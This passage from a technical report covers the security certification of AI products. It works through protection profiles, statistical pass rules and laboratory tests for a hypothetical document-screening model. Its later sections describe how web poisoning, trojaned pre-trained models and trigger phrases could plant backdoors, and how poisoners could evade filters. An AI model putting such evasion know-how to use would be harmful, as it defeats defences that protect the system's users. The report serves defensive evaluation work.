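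The second certificate raised the assurance level from EAL2 to EAL4, which meant that the laboratory examined more evidence about the same two functions. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) keeps the same threat, assumptions and exclusions. Brown's *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9* (2024) records that the evaluators again spent six weeks on testing and again aimed their penetration test at the protected models. The sec-certs database of certification documents lists both certificates as active, the first until April 2027 (*Huawei MindSpore 1.2*) and the second until April 2029 (*Huawei MindSpore 1.9*).

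### Assets, threats and assumptions

Once the boundary is settled, the writers list the assets, the things the product must protect. For the screening product, these are the training documents, labels, downloaded model, filter settings, weights and records of each document's source. Some need secrecy, some need protection from tampering, and the weights need both.

A threat names an attacker, an action and an asset. The profile for the screening product would need at least these:

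- An outsider publishes web pages that put a backdoor into the next model.
- Somebody hides a backdoor in the downloaded language model.
- An employee or intruder copies or replaces the file of weights.
- A customer copies the model by recording its answers.
- A customer uses the answers to learn whether a document was in the training data, or what it contained.

The first threat needs a limit on how many documents the poisoner can contribute. A poisoner who wrote half of the million documents would almost certainly succeed, so no product could meet a profile without a limit. The writers might specify an outsider who gets up to 1,000 documents into a month's collection. Buyers can also see from the limit which attackers the certificate doesn't cover.

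The writers should ask who could make each assumption false. "Customers keep their access keys secret" is acceptable because customers can ensure this themselves. "All training documents are genuine" is not acceptable, because the poisoner on the list of threats makes it false. "Employees with access to the weights are honest" is not acceptable either, but the writers can narrow it to "no two employees conspire" and then require two people to approve every export of the weights file. MindSpore's third assumption is that developers do not use the retraining function while the model is in service. The screening company could similarly assume that its model never learns from customers' queries, but the writers should make this a requirement instead, because the company controls it and a laboratory can check it.

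### From objectives to requirements

Every threat must lead to at least one objective, and every objective for the product must lead to at least one requirement. In MindSpore's case, a single threat, evasion, leads to one objective and one defensive requirement. The first threat to the screening product leads to two objectives, which are to keep most poisoned documents out of training and to be able to find and remove those that got in once somebody reports them. The theft of weights also leads to two objectives. The product must restrict access to the file, and the cloud provider must protect the servers.

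Part 2 of the Common Criteria, the catalogue of functional requirements, already covers much of what these objectives require. For an ordinary firewall, the Sidewinder G2, sec-certs lists requirements from the catalogue's classes for audit, identification and authentication, user data protection, and security management. The screening company could use the same classes, with little change, to require that the gateway identify a customer before answering, that only named employees may open the weights or change the filter's settings, and that the product log who did so. The catalogue also has a requirement for maximum quotas, which would cover a cap on queries.

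Three other needs fit the catalogue poorly. The first is detection at a stated rate, because a catalogue requirement normally describes something the product does every time. The second is provenance of training data. The catalogue's existing material on audit logs is close to this, but an ordinary log records what users did, while a provenance record has to link each document to its source, its date and every model trained on it. The third is a limit on what the answers reveal, because access rules control who may ask a question but don't limit what a permitted customer can work out from 50,000 answers.

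If the catalogue lacks a requirement, the writers may define an extended one. Huawei defined a class named FAI, for artificial intelligence, with one family of requirements for attacks on deep-learning models and another for defences. Its descriptions of both families mention training-data privacy and model confidentiality as possible targets of attack. Huawei wrote requirements only for accuracy, though, so anyone drafting one on copying or membership tests can place it in these families but has no wording to reuse.

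The accuracy requirements are the most useful precedent in the certificate because they are numerical. One test uses ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures in ten categories. The unprotected network classifies 94.93 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, but none under a standard attack. Once the network had been retrained with MindArmour, Huawei measured 83.49 per cent on ordinary pictures and 43.55 per cent on attacked ones. To pass, a repeat of the test must exceed 66.79 per cent and 34.84 per cent respectively.

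A laboratory has already passed a defence that works less than half of the time, which partly answers Patel's doubt about what a functional requirement for a classifier could specify. The pair of thresholds is worth copying because a defence that resisted attacks by ruining the model's ordinary accuracy would fail the first threshold, just as a filter that flagged every document ought to fail a limit on false alarms.

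Huawei's method of setting the thresholds is a bad precedent. Each threshold is about 80 per cent of the result Huawei had measured for its own defence, so a weaker defence would have faced a lower pass mark. The calculation does not take account of what a customer needs. A protection profile can set a minimum that applies to every vendor and allow a vendor to claim more.

According to *Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022), the evaluators repeated all of Huawei's test cases, and also tried MindSpore's adversarial images on other models and attacked the protected models with images from other frameworks. They found no exploitable vulnerabilities. Yet Huawei's figures show that more than half of the attacked pictures in the example still fooled the protected network, so the evaluators must have had some standard for which successful attacks counted. The public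 report does not give that standard, and the technical report is confidential. A protection profile should state the standard openly.

### Attaching evaluation methods

A numerical requirement is of little use if each laboratory measures it differently. ISO/IEC's 2022 final draft of Part 4 of the Common Criteria, which covers evaluation methods, gives two starting points. The profile's writers can make the general work units of an assurance requirement more specific, or they can start from a functional requirement and work out what the evaluator should look for in the vendor's description, in the user guidance and in tests. The second suits the screening product because the new functional requirements are the difficult part.

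A method specifies, among other things, its objective, the material the developer must supply, the tools, the competence the evaluator needs, the steps, the pass criteria and the content of the report. If a profile requires a method, evaluators must follow it to reach a verdict. The vendor must list the method in the security target and may not add, alter or remove any method. A vendor with only its own security target cannot attach such a method, which is a strong reason to write a profile. The evaluation authority can refuse to approve a method and then decline evaluations that depend on it, so the profile's writers would do well to consult the authority early.

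Methods under Part 4 are meant to be objective, repeatable and reproducible. For a poisoning test, these aims conflict. If all laboratories plant the same 200 documents, their results will agree, but vendors will soon obtain the documents and tune their filters to them. If each evaluator writes new documents, the test is much closer to a real attack, but two laboratories may get different rates for the same filter. Using some shared documents and some new ones seems to be the best available option.

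### Work under way

ISO/IEC has begun adapting the Common Criteria to AI. Its project 26160, on evaluating AI functionality, started on 3 February 2026, according to the project's entry, and was still at the newly registered stage in mid-2026. The document is meant to provide notes on applying existing assurance requirements and work units to AI, and it "also considers" new functional requirements in an extended class. This wording suggests that guidance for evaluators is more likely to arrive than a ready-made requirement, for example on detection rates.

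The International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC), held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October 2026, had two French proposals on its programme. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) is the abstract for a talk about a working group that ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, launched in 2025 with French laboratories and other organisations. The group has produced general approaches, based on the Common Criteria with some extensions, that are not tied to particular uses or assurance levels. ANSSI intends to seek international approval for them.

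The other proposal comes from CLR Labs, a French testing laboratory. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes a modular protection profile for machine-learning systems in general. In a modular profile, a base sets out what all products share, and modules add requirements for particular features. Besides the talks on these two proposals, the ICCC programme included talks on systems with large language models and on evaluating AI-based technology. It also included a panel on AI cybersecurity evaluation, whose speakers included the editor of a related standard, ISO/IEC 25959.

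A broad profile avoids the need to negotiate a separate one for every use of AI. It can supply the parts common to document screening, medical imaging and speech recognition, such as access to weights, logging and the structure of a requirement, but it can hardly set one detection rate for all three. Someone who knows about document screening, for example, will still have to choose the numbers for it, and a module would be a convenient place for them.

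### Attacking the model or the system around it

CLR Labs also disagrees with the prevailing approach to testing AI security, which concentrates on exploiting the model itself, as the MindSpore penetration tests did. It argues that vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing of AI-specific assets can be a solid basis for certification. It takes the list of assets from prEN 18282, the draft European standard.

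There are good reasons for this. Laboratories already have the staff and procedures for ordinary penetration testing, and two evaluators are more likely to agree on whether a server accepted a forged login than on whether a poisoned document was cleverly written. It also fits the attacker's incentives, since somebody who can replace the weights file does not need to spend months planting web pages. MindSpore's evaluators made the opposite mistake when they attacked protected models thoroughly but assumed that everything around them was secure.

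Four incidents at the screening company show where each approach works. In the first, an intruder steals an administrator's password and turns the filter down until it flags almost nothing. In the second, an engineer leaves an old test server online, and it answers unlimited queries. An ordinary penetration test could expose both weaknesses. A laboratory would miss the first if it measured the filter only at its proper setting, and the second if it queried the model only through the official gateway.

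In the third incident, an outsider publishes 1,000 poisoned pages, and the collector picks them up as designed. In the fourth, a paying customer stays within the quota and trains a substitute model on the answers. Neither attacker breaks into anything, so a penetration tester could examine every login and server, find no fault, and still not know whether either attack would succeed. To find out, someone has to plant the documents or train the substitute.

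The CLR Labs approach is therefore a sound way to evaluate how well weights, settings and stored data are protected, but it is a poor substitute for attacking the model when the attacker uses only permitted channels, as in poisoning from the public web or copying through queries. If a profile relied on ordinary penetration testing alone, its writers would have to move those two threats into the assumptions, and buyers should check for that. The draft standard from which CLR Labs takes its assets has a separate heading for poisoning resistance testing, so one document can evidently cover both kinds of test. The profile for the screening product should require both.

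### A specimen

The illustrative fragment below contains one poisoning requirement and one access requirement, each with an evaluation method under some of the headings from Part 4. No standards body has adopted it, and its figures are placeholders because the sample sizes and thresholds need their own statistical justification.

| | Poisoning requirement (illustrative) | Access requirement (illustrative) |
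|---|---|---|
| Threat | An outsider gets up to 1,000 poisoned web documents into one month's collection | A customer with two accounts uses automated queries to train a substitute model |
| Requirement | Before training, the product shall flag at least 90 per cent of poisoned web documents and no more than 1.5 per cent of harmless documents | The product shall answer at most 50,000 queries per account in any 30 days and return only "pass" or "hold". A substitute trained on 100,000 answers shall agree with the product on at most 80 per cent of test documents |
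| Input from the developer | A separate copy of the collector and filter, the filter's design, and an archive of one month's documents | Two ordinary customer accounts on a separate copy of the gateway and model |
| Evaluator's competence | Experience of writing poisoned text against a known defence | Experience of training text classifiers |
| Steps | Plant 100 documents from a set that all laboratories share and 100 written after studying the filter. Run the collector and filter. Count the flags among the planted documents and in a checked sample of harmless ones | Send queries until the gateway refuses. Inspect the answers for anything beyond the mark. Train the substitute. Compare it with the product on new documents, half of which the product holds |
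| Pass | At least 90 flags in each group of 100, and false alarms within the limit | The quota holds, the answers contain only the mark, and agreement stays within the limit |
| Report | Both detection rates, the false-alarm rate and the types of document that got through | The number of answers obtained, the training method and the agreement reached |

The poisoning requirement applies the pass mark to each group separately. Otherwise, a filter that caught all 100 shared documents but only 80 of the 100 new ones would average 90 per cent and pass, even though the new documents better indicate how it would perform against a capable attacker. The damaged filter misses every poisoned document, so it would fail.

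However, the requirement measures only what the filter flags, not whether the documents that get through are enough to plant a backdoor. At a detection rate of 90 per cent, 100 of the outsider's 1,000 documents would reach the training program. A stricter profile would require the laboratory to retrain the model on what the filter let through and test it for the trigger, which would cost considerably more.

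The access requirement includes both rules and an agreement rate. An evaluator can check the rules, which cover the quota and the content of the answers, much as they would check an account lockout. Measuring the agreement rate takes an experiment, and the result depends on the choice of test documents. The product passes 92 per cent of ordinary documents, so a program that passed everything would agree with it 92 per cent of the time without having learned anything. On a test set with equal numbers of passed and held documents, the same program would score only 50 per cent.

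Quite possibly, no product could meet the access requirement. A hundred thousand answers are a lot of training material, and a competent evaluator may well exceed 80 per cent agreement even without confidence scores. The writers could then lower the quota, but not far, because the largest customer needs 40,000 queries a month. Or they could drop the claim that copying is difficult and require the gateway to detect customers who are copying. That requirement would need a detection rate and a false-alarm rate too, and every false alarm would cut off a paying customer.

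## Turning statistical behaviour into claims that can be tested

The specimen profile requires the filter to flag at least 90 per cent of poisoned web documents, and a filter passes if it flags at least 90 in each group of 100. The requirement concerns the filter's true detection rate, meaning the share it would catch over an unlimited supply of such documents, but the evaluator sees only a sample. A filter can therefore pass without meeting the requirement. Suppose a filter catches every document in the shared set but only 85 per cent of newly written ones in the long run. It has about a 10 per cent chance of catching at least 90 of the 100 new documents and passing.

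### What a testable claim contains

A vendor's claim that a filter "detects poisoning" is too vague for a laboratory to refute. A testable claim needs a specified population of attacks, a rate, a confidence level and a pass rule. The table gives these for the screening company's filter, with illustrative figures.

| Part of the claim | Wording for the screening filter (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Population of attacks | Web documents with a trigger phrase and the label "pass". The evaluator writes them by a published procedure and picks topics, lengths and phrases at random |
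| Rate | At its normal setting, the filter flags at least 90 per cent of them |
| Confidence level | 95 per cent: a filter with a lower rate has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing |
| Pass rule | The evaluator plants 300 documents, and the filter may miss no more than 21 |

Defining the population of attacks takes the most work, because a rate means little until the reader knows which attacks it covers. The writers must also define a single trial. For the filter, the natural choice is one planted document. For copying through queries, a trial would have to be one customer's whole campaign, since a single query does no harm. The writers also need a rule for ambiguous outcomes. If the collector crashes on a planted document and discards it, for example, the document never reaches training, but the filter hasn't caught it either.

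The 95 per cent confidence level limits how often an inadequate filter passes. People often misread it as the probability that a certified filter meets the claim. Suppose vendors submit 100 filters with true rates just under 90 per cent and 20 with true rates of 95 per cent. Under the pass rule in the table, about 5 of the inadequate filters and 19 of the good ones would pass, so roughly a fifth of the certificates would go to inadequate filters. That share depends on how many inadequate filters vendors submit, which the laboratory does not control.

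### How many attacks to plant

The simplest pass rule allows no misses at all. Let $p$ be the filter's true detection rate, and assume that catching one document has no bearing on whether it catches the next. The chance that it catches all $n$ planted documents is then $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times. The writers want a filter at the edge of the claimed rate to have at most a 5 per cent chance of doing this:

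$$p^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(p) \le \ln(0.05)$. Because $\ln(p)$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(p)}$$

For a claimed rate of 95 per cent, the required number of documents is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, so the evaluator needs 59. Filters with lower rates are even less likely to catch all 59, so the calculation covers them as well.

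If the rule allows one miss, the chance of exactly one miss has to be added. The miss could be any of the $n$ documents, which gives

$$p^n + n(1-p)p^{n-1} \le 0.05$$

This has no neat solution, but $n$ can be found by trying successive values. At a claimed rate of 95 per cent, the chance is 5.2 per cent with 92 documents and just below 5 per cent with 93.

| Claimed detection rate | Documents needed if no misses are allowed | Documents needed if one miss is allowed |
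|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

All figures in the table are for 95 per cent confidence. Those in the column for no misses are close to 3 divided by the permitted miss rate, an approximation called the rule of three. Cutting the permitted miss rate to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many documents.

High rates quickly become too much work to test. If an evaluator needs 20 minutes to write a convincing poisoned document, 59 documents take about 20 hours and 2,995 take about 1,000 hours. Testing is harder still if the claim is that poisoning will not plant a backdoor, rather than that the filter will flag poisoned documents. Each trial then requires poisoning a collection, retraining the model on it and looking for the backdoor. Fifty-nine such trials would require as many retrainings as the screening company carries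 out in almost five years.

If a laboratory planted 200 documents and the filter missed ten, the observed detection rate would be 95 per cent. But a filter with a true rate of about 91.7 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of missing ten or fewer, so the result supports a claim that the filter detects at least 91 per cent of such documents, but not a claim of at least 95 per cent.

### Passing a bad defence and failing a good one

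A test can pass a defence that falls short of the claim, which harms buyers, or fail one that meets it, which harms vendors, at least initially. The confidence level limits only the first error. A vendor who fears failing by bad luck may make the filter so strict that it flags far too many harmless documents.

The next table compares four pass rules for a claimed detection rate of 90 per cent. It gives the chance that filters of different quality would pass.

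| Pass rule | True rate 85% | True rate 90% | True rate 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents, at most 10 misses (the specimen's mark for one group) | 10% | 58% | 99% |
| 29 documents, no misses | 1% | 5% | 23% |
| 100 documents, at most 4 misses | under 0.1% | 2% | 44% |
| 300 documents, at most 21 misses | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

The specimen's pass mark is too lenient to support its claim. Allowing at most four misses would fix this, but the screening company's filter, with its true rate of 95 per cent, would then fail more often than not. A rule that allows no misses needs fewer documents but would fail the same filter about three times in four. With 300 documents, the chance of passing a filter that falls short of the claim and the chance of failing this one both drop to about 5 per cent. If the specimen applied the 300-document rule to the shared documents and again to the new ones,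 a filter with a true rate of 95 per cent on each would pass both tests about nine times in ten.

A filter whose true rate is exactly 90 per cent will not reliably pass any of the rules that support a 90 per cent claim, so a vendor should claim a lower rate than it believes its filter achieves. If the screening company's own tests have convinced it that the true rate is 95 per cent, it should still claim only 90.

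These calculations assume that the vendor takes the test once. Suppose a vendor has a filter just below the claimed rate and submits it again after every failure, and the evaluator writes new documents each time. If the chance of passing by luck is 5 per cent on each attempt, the chance of passing at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

This comes to 23 per cent for five attempts and 40 per cent for ten. The same thing happens if the vendor tries several laboratories, or submits ten slightly different versions and sells whichever passes. An evaluator can also cause the problem by planting extra documents after an unlucky start and stopping once the filter is back within the limit.

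The evaluation authority could reduce the problem by counting attempts across laboratories and publishing the count with the certificate. It could also allow a fixed number of attempts and divide the 5 per cent chance of a false pass between them. With three attempts, each gets 1.67 per cent, and the sample needed to claim 95 per cent detection with no misses rises from 59 documents to 80. A vendor who has repaired the filter deserves a new test, but the evaluator should check that the filter itself has changed.

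### An opponent does not draw attacks at random

The formulas account for chance variation in which documents the evaluator wrote. Planting more documents reduces only that source of error.

Suppose the evaluator's procedure puts every trigger phrase in the footer, and the filter catches 295 of 300 documents. A poisoner then works the phrase into an ordinary sentence in the middle of each of 1,000 documents, and all of them get through. The evaluator's estimate was sound, but only for documents with the phrase in the footer. Planting 3,000 such documents would have narrowed the confidence interval without revealing the weakness. As part of attack potential, the laboratory has to rate separately how much skill and time the poisoner needs to find a style that works.

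The formulas also assume that the trials are independent, but variants of one attack are not. An evaluator might write ten templates and turn each into 30 documents by changing the names and dates. If the filter catches all 300, the no-miss formula appears to support a claim of 99 per cent. But the filter will probably treat the 30 copies of a template much alike. If it treats them exactly alike, the evaluator has run only ten trials, and ten catches out of ten support a claim of 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Generating thousands of documents with a language model can easily cause the same problem, since the documents may differ in wording but share whatever feature the filter detects.

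A laboratory should report how many distinct attack methods it tried and how well the filter performed against each. The certificate can then give a rate for documents written using a named method, which is a narrower claim than a rate for poisoning in general.

### Error rates for fingerprints and faces

Certification of biometric devices already relies on measured error rates. A phone that unlocks with a fingerprint compares a new reading with a stored one. Its false reject rate is the share of the rightful owner's attempts that it rejects. Its false accept rate is the share of attempts by other people, using their own fingers, that it accepts.

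The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, certifies sign-in technology under its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At the stricter levels for sign-in devices, the false accept rate must be below 1 in 10,000 and the false reject rate below 5 per cent. The laboratory calculates an upper bound on the true rate at 80 per cent confidence, and that bound, not just the measured rate, must be below the limit.

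With 245 people, the laboratory can compare 29,890 pairs. If it finds no false accepts, the upper bound on the false accept rate is 1.61 divided by 29,890, or about 0.005 per cent, which is well within the limit. The 1.61 is derived in the same way as the 3 in the rule of three, but it allows a 20 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the same result would give a bound of about 0.01 per cent, right at the limit. The lower confidence level reduces the cost of testing, but it gives a system at the edge of the requirement about one chance in five of passing.

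The 29,890 pairs come from only 245 people, so one person with unusual fingerprints can affect hundreds of comparisons. If there are any false accepts, the laboratory allows for this by bootstrapping. It draws 245 people at random from the original group, with repeats allowed, resamples their attempts and recalculates the rate. It does this at least 1,000 times and uses the 80th percentile of the recalculated rates as the upper bound. In a simulation with 298,900 comparisons, FIDO Alliance found that a system could make 23 false accepts and still pass, compared with 17 if 95 per cent confidence had been required.

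A poisoning test could borrow this method by resampling whole templates instead of single documents, so that 30 copies of one template would not count as 30 separate pieces of evidence. With only ten templates, the result would still be rough. The rulebook also requires the device to keep the same setting for the whole test and for both error rates. The screening company's filter needs the same rule. Otherwise, the company could use a strict setting while the evaluator counts detections and a lenient one while it counts false alarms.

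FIDO Alliance also acknowledges that vendors will aim well below the limits to avoid failing by chance. However, its summary table and its text disagree on which of the four levels for sign-in devices must meet the limit of 1 in 10,000. A vendor could reasonably ask for this to be settled before paying for a test with 245 people.

The false accept rate measures how often a device accepts other people who make no effort to deceive it. FIDO Alliance notes that the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack, and this limitation matters more for poisoning. To test resistance to a dedicated attack, a laboratory has to make fakes.

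### Why fakes need a rate for each type

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the standard for testing defences against presentation attacks, in which somebody presents a sensor with a fake fingerprint, a photograph of a face or something similar. In its introduction, ISO/IEC (2023) explains why the usual biometric statistics only partly apply to these tests. A laboratory can expect similar error rates when it tests a device on another group of people, but not when it tests the device on another set of fakes. By varying the material, thickness, moisture and age of a fake fingerprint, a laboratory could define tens of thousands of attack types. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still would not transfer to a new material.

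Poisoned text has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because text can be varied in more ways than a fake finger can. People who write harmless documents, like ordinary users of a fingerprint reader, are not trying to trigger a false alarm. A confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is therefore much more trustworthy than one for the detection rate, provided that the sample resembles the documents the collector gathers.

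ISO/IEC also gives an example of how averages can mislead. A laboratory tests two systems with ten types of fake. The first detects every fake of nine types and none of the tenth, so it averages 90 per cent. The second detects 85 per cent of each type. In a security analysis, the first system is worse despite its higher average, because an attacker who learns about the tenth type can get in every time. It would be the better system only if something prevented attackers from using that type.

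The standard therefore requires a separate error rate for each type, with a type defined as fakes made by the same recipe from different people's features. It also defines a worst-case figure, which is the error rate for the most successful type within a given attack potential. Both ideas apply directly to the filter. The specimen profile already separates shared documents from new ones, but a filter could catch 90 of the 100 new documents while missing all ten of one style. Reporting by style would reveal this, but the number of documents needed grows in proportion to the number of styles, so ten styles with 300 documents each would take 3,000 documents.

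FIDO Alliance accepts a smaller sample. Its laboratories choose 14 types of fake and make one of each type for each of 15 people, or 210 fakes in all. They present each fake ten times, which gives 150 presentations per type. To meet a limit of 7 per cent, a device may accept at most ten of the 150 presentations for each type. For remote identity checks, where software compares a selfie with an identity document, FIDO Alliance adds a limit of 4 per cent across all 2,100 presentations, and a product must meet both limits. ISO/IEC widened coverage in the final draft of its 2024 standard for mobile devices, raising the recommended minimum from three types of fake to six.

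Unlike the rules for false accepts, the FIDO Alliance's limits for fakes make no allowance for chance. If presentations were independent, a type of fake with a true success rate of 10 per cent would have about an 11 per cent chance of staying within the limit of ten. A device that every type fools 5 per cent of the time meets the requirement, but it would pass all 14 tests only about once in seven tries. Applying the limit to every type therefore gives the vendor many chances to fail by bad luck, and anyone writing a poisoning profile should calculate that risk before copying the rule.

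Two of the FIDO Alliance's procedures would improve the poisoning test. Laboratories must tailor four of the 14 types of fake to the device's technology, which brings the test closer to what an informed attacker would do. They must also check that the fakes work, for example by trying them on a system without a detector. Similarly, an evaluator of the filter could train a small model on unfiltered poisoned documents and see whether a backdoor appears. Otherwise, the evaluator may credit the filter with catching documents that would have done no damage.

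Another FIDO Alliance procedure would be harmful in the poisoning test. Laboratories must give the vendor the recipes for the fakes well before the test, which lets the vendor tune the device to them. That may be tolerable in the FIDO Alliance's tests, which aim to cover only fakes that require little expertise. In the poisoning test, sharing the recipes would defeat the purpose of writing new documents.

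### How biometric tests fit into the Common Criteria

The three-part standard ISO/IEC 19989 covers the security evaluation of biometric systems. According to FIDO Alliance's summary, Part 2 covers testing how well a system recognises people, and Part 3 covers testing how well it detects fakes. Most attacks inside the system, such as replacing a captured image before the comparison, fall under ordinary security evaluation. The screening product needs the same division between statistical tests and penetration tests. The Biometric iTC, an international technical community, also includes false accept, false reject and attack accept rates among the terms in its supporting document for Common Criteria evaluations.

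Statistical error rates are an imperfect fit for the Common Criteria, which aim for results that another laboratory could reproduce. ISO/IEC concedes that error rates for detecting biometric fakes are not necessarily reproducible by different laboratories, or even comparable across similar tests. If a type of fake succeeds in 3 per cent of presentations, the test shows that it can succeed, but a more practised tester might manage 30 per cent. Tests that use poisoned documents have the same problem. A laboratory can make its counting reproducible and publish its procedure, but the measured rate will still depend partly on the evaluator's skill in writing the documents.

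### Random numbers and the need for a model

A cryptographic device needs numbers that an attacker can't predict, and often obtains them from a physical source such as electrical noise in a circuit. Statistical tests on the output can reveal some faults, such as too many ones, but they can't show that the output is unpredictable. If a program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher, its output passes ordinary statistical tests, yet anyone with the key can predict every bit.

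Two documents dominate this kind of evaluation: AIS 20/31, from the German certification scheme, and SP 800-90B, from the American standards institute NIST. Both combine tests with a model of the source, in which the developer has to explain what makes the output unpredictable. The evaluator then compares this explanation with the measurements. The method is still developing. The 2026 ICCC conference programme included a talk by a German certifier on applying AIS 20/31 in virtualised environments and another on validating entropy sources, the components that supply the unpredictability.

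An evaluator needs the model to draw conclusions from a sample about keys the device has not yet produced. In a simplified case, suppose the developer can justify, from the physics of the circuit, that each bit is independent of the others and has the same chance of being a one. That chance is then the only unknown, and a million bits are enough to estimate it to within about 0.1 percentage points. If it is 51 per cent, an attacker's best guess at a 128-bit key is about 13 times as likely to be right as with a perfect source, but the chance of success is still negligible.

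The screening company could offer a similar argument for its filter. It might claim that a backdoor takes hold only if the trigger phrase appears in at least 200 documents, and that the filter flags phrases that recur unusually often. The evaluator could test the first claim by training models with fewer poisoned documents, and the second by measuring how many repetitions the filter needs to flag a phrase. If both claims held up, the evaluator would have a reason to expect the filter to catch poisoned documents unlike those in the sample.

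However, a poisoner can study the explanation and look for an exception. For example, several different phrases might produce the same backdoor without any of them recurring often enough to attract attention. The evaluator can use the company's argument to decide where to look for such exceptions, but the argument does not justify the kind of prediction that physics allows for a circuit.

### The draft standard for neural networks

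ISO/IEC is also preparing a standard, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical tests for neural networks such as the screening model. It provides a methodology for assessing robustness, meaning a network's ability to maintain its performance under changed or hostile conditions. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to the project's entry, and in June ISO/IEC still listed the standard as under development.

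The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires an organisation to describe the conditions in which it will use the network and the disturbances the network should withstand, such as typing errors in a text. The organisation must set a threshold before the assessment and justify it, which stops a vendor from choosing the threshold after seeing the result. If there is no threshold at the outset, however, the developer may set one during development based on the network's baseline performance. This is close to how Huawei set its thresholds for MindSpore.

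For direct tests, the network counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold, but the draft does not say how many inputs must be tested. A network that handled five altered inputs correctly would have a measured failure rate of zero, although five successes out of five show only that the success rate is at least 55 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The draft requires test data to represent the network's conditions of use, so an assessor could object that five inputs do not. One method it describes, borrowed from reliability engineering, does use a formal statistical test of whether the probability of failure is below a critical level.

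ISO/IEC describes such methods as "not sound", a technical term meaning that they provide no guarantee, although they can search widely and find counterexamples. The very short clause on hostile inputs suggests measuring how often the network errs when an attack algorithm may change each input by up to a fixed amount. The draft covers altered inputs to a network but has no procedure for dealing with tampered training data.

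The screening company could still use the draft in two ways. The draft requires networks that keep learning to be assessed on both the old and the new data, which would be a sensible check after each monthly retraining. If the filter is a neural network, poisoned documents are its inputs, so the draft's method for typing errors also applies. The evaluator would take documents the filter catches, swap neighbouring letters at random and count how many now get through. The evaluator should keep a separate count for each original document, because altered copies of the same document are not independent trials.

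## Testing defences against data and model poisoning

Planting poisoned documents and counting how many are flagged tests only the filter, but customers depend on the trained model. A laboratory therefore needs to test how the screening company's whole pipeline handles poisoned data, from the records of where documents came from to the company's response after somebody reports an attack. It also needs to examine the downloaded language model, which never passes through the filter.

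### Provenance and integrity

The evaluator can start with the rule-based controls. To check provenance, the evaluator traces 200 random documents to their entries in the record and 200 entries back to their documents. A document without an entry may have bypassed the collector, and an entry without a document suggests that somebody has replaced or deleted the document.

Integrity controls usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Altering a single character of the file changes the code. The evaluator tests these controls on a separate copy of the pipeline by changing one stored document, one of the clerks' labels and one byte of the downloaded model, then starting the retraining. The pipeline should refuse all three files.

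A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since somebody calculated the hash. If a web page or pre-trained model was already poisoned by then, the hash will still match. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, considered attackers who download a popular model, insert a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. The evaluator should therefore confirm that the company took its model from the right publisher, compare the network's structure with the published design, and scan the file for ordinary malicious code. These checks are fairly easy, but they will not reveal a backdoor in the weights.

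### Planting the poison

Next, the evaluator adds poisoned documents to an archived month's collection. The company must not know which documents are poisoned or how many there are, and some test collections should contain none. Otherwise, staff who expect an attack could make the filter stricter for the test.

Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, sort attackers by what they know and what they can do. An attacker may know everything about a system, only its general design, or nothing exact. Separately, an attacker may be able to read, add to or modify the training data. The outsider in the specimen profile can only add web documents. The evaluator should still assume the outsider knows how the filter works, because a filter that depends on secrecy may fail as soon as an employee leaves. A dishonest clerk could modify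 labels in the licensed archives, so the evaluator should run a separate test with changed labels.

The evaluator should also vary the number of planted documents. A filter that looks for recurring phrases may catch nearly all of 1,000 similar documents but few of 50, because 50 repetitions in a million documents hardly stand out. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that detection depends heavily on how intensively an attacker poisons the data. The laboratory should report each style's detection rate separately for different numbers of planted documents, for instance 50, 250 and 1,000, because a single rate measured at 1,000 would overstate how well the filter detects smaller attacks.

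### How a filter recognises poison

The simplest detectors flag outliers, which are documents that differ greatly from the rest in features such as rare words, near-duplicates or labels that do not fit the content. These detectors need only the documents and labels, but a poisoner may evade them by writing ordinary-looking text. In image recognition, researchers have poisoned training sets with examples that all looked normal and carried correct labels.

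Other detectors look for outliers in internal representations. When a model processes a document, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the document. The company can train a trial model on the unfiltered collection and record these numbers for every document labelled "pass". Most of these documents have the label because of their content, but the poisoned ones have it because of the trigger, so their representations may differ. One common method finds the direction in which the representations vary most and flags the documents that lie furthest along it. This requires the documents, their labels, the trial model's weights and an extra round of training.

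The groups do not always separate. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined language models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the internal representation of a harmful request close to those of harmless requests. The representation still differed clearly from that of the same request without the trigger, but a filter rarely has both versions to compare. A few poisoned documents may also affect the main direction of variation too little for the method to find them.

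The documents the evaluator writes after studying the filter should exploit the weakness in the filter's method. If the filter flags odd wording, some planted documents should be fluent. If it flags clusters of similar documents, some should have little in common except the trigger.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose a poisoner gets 250 documents into a month's collection of a million. The company's filter, with its detection rate of 95 per cent, catches about 238 and misses about 12. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,750 harmless documents. The share of flags that are correct is

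$$\frac{0.95 \times 250}{0.95 \times 250 + 0.01 \times 999{,}750} = \frac{237.5}{10{,}235} \approx 2.3\%$$

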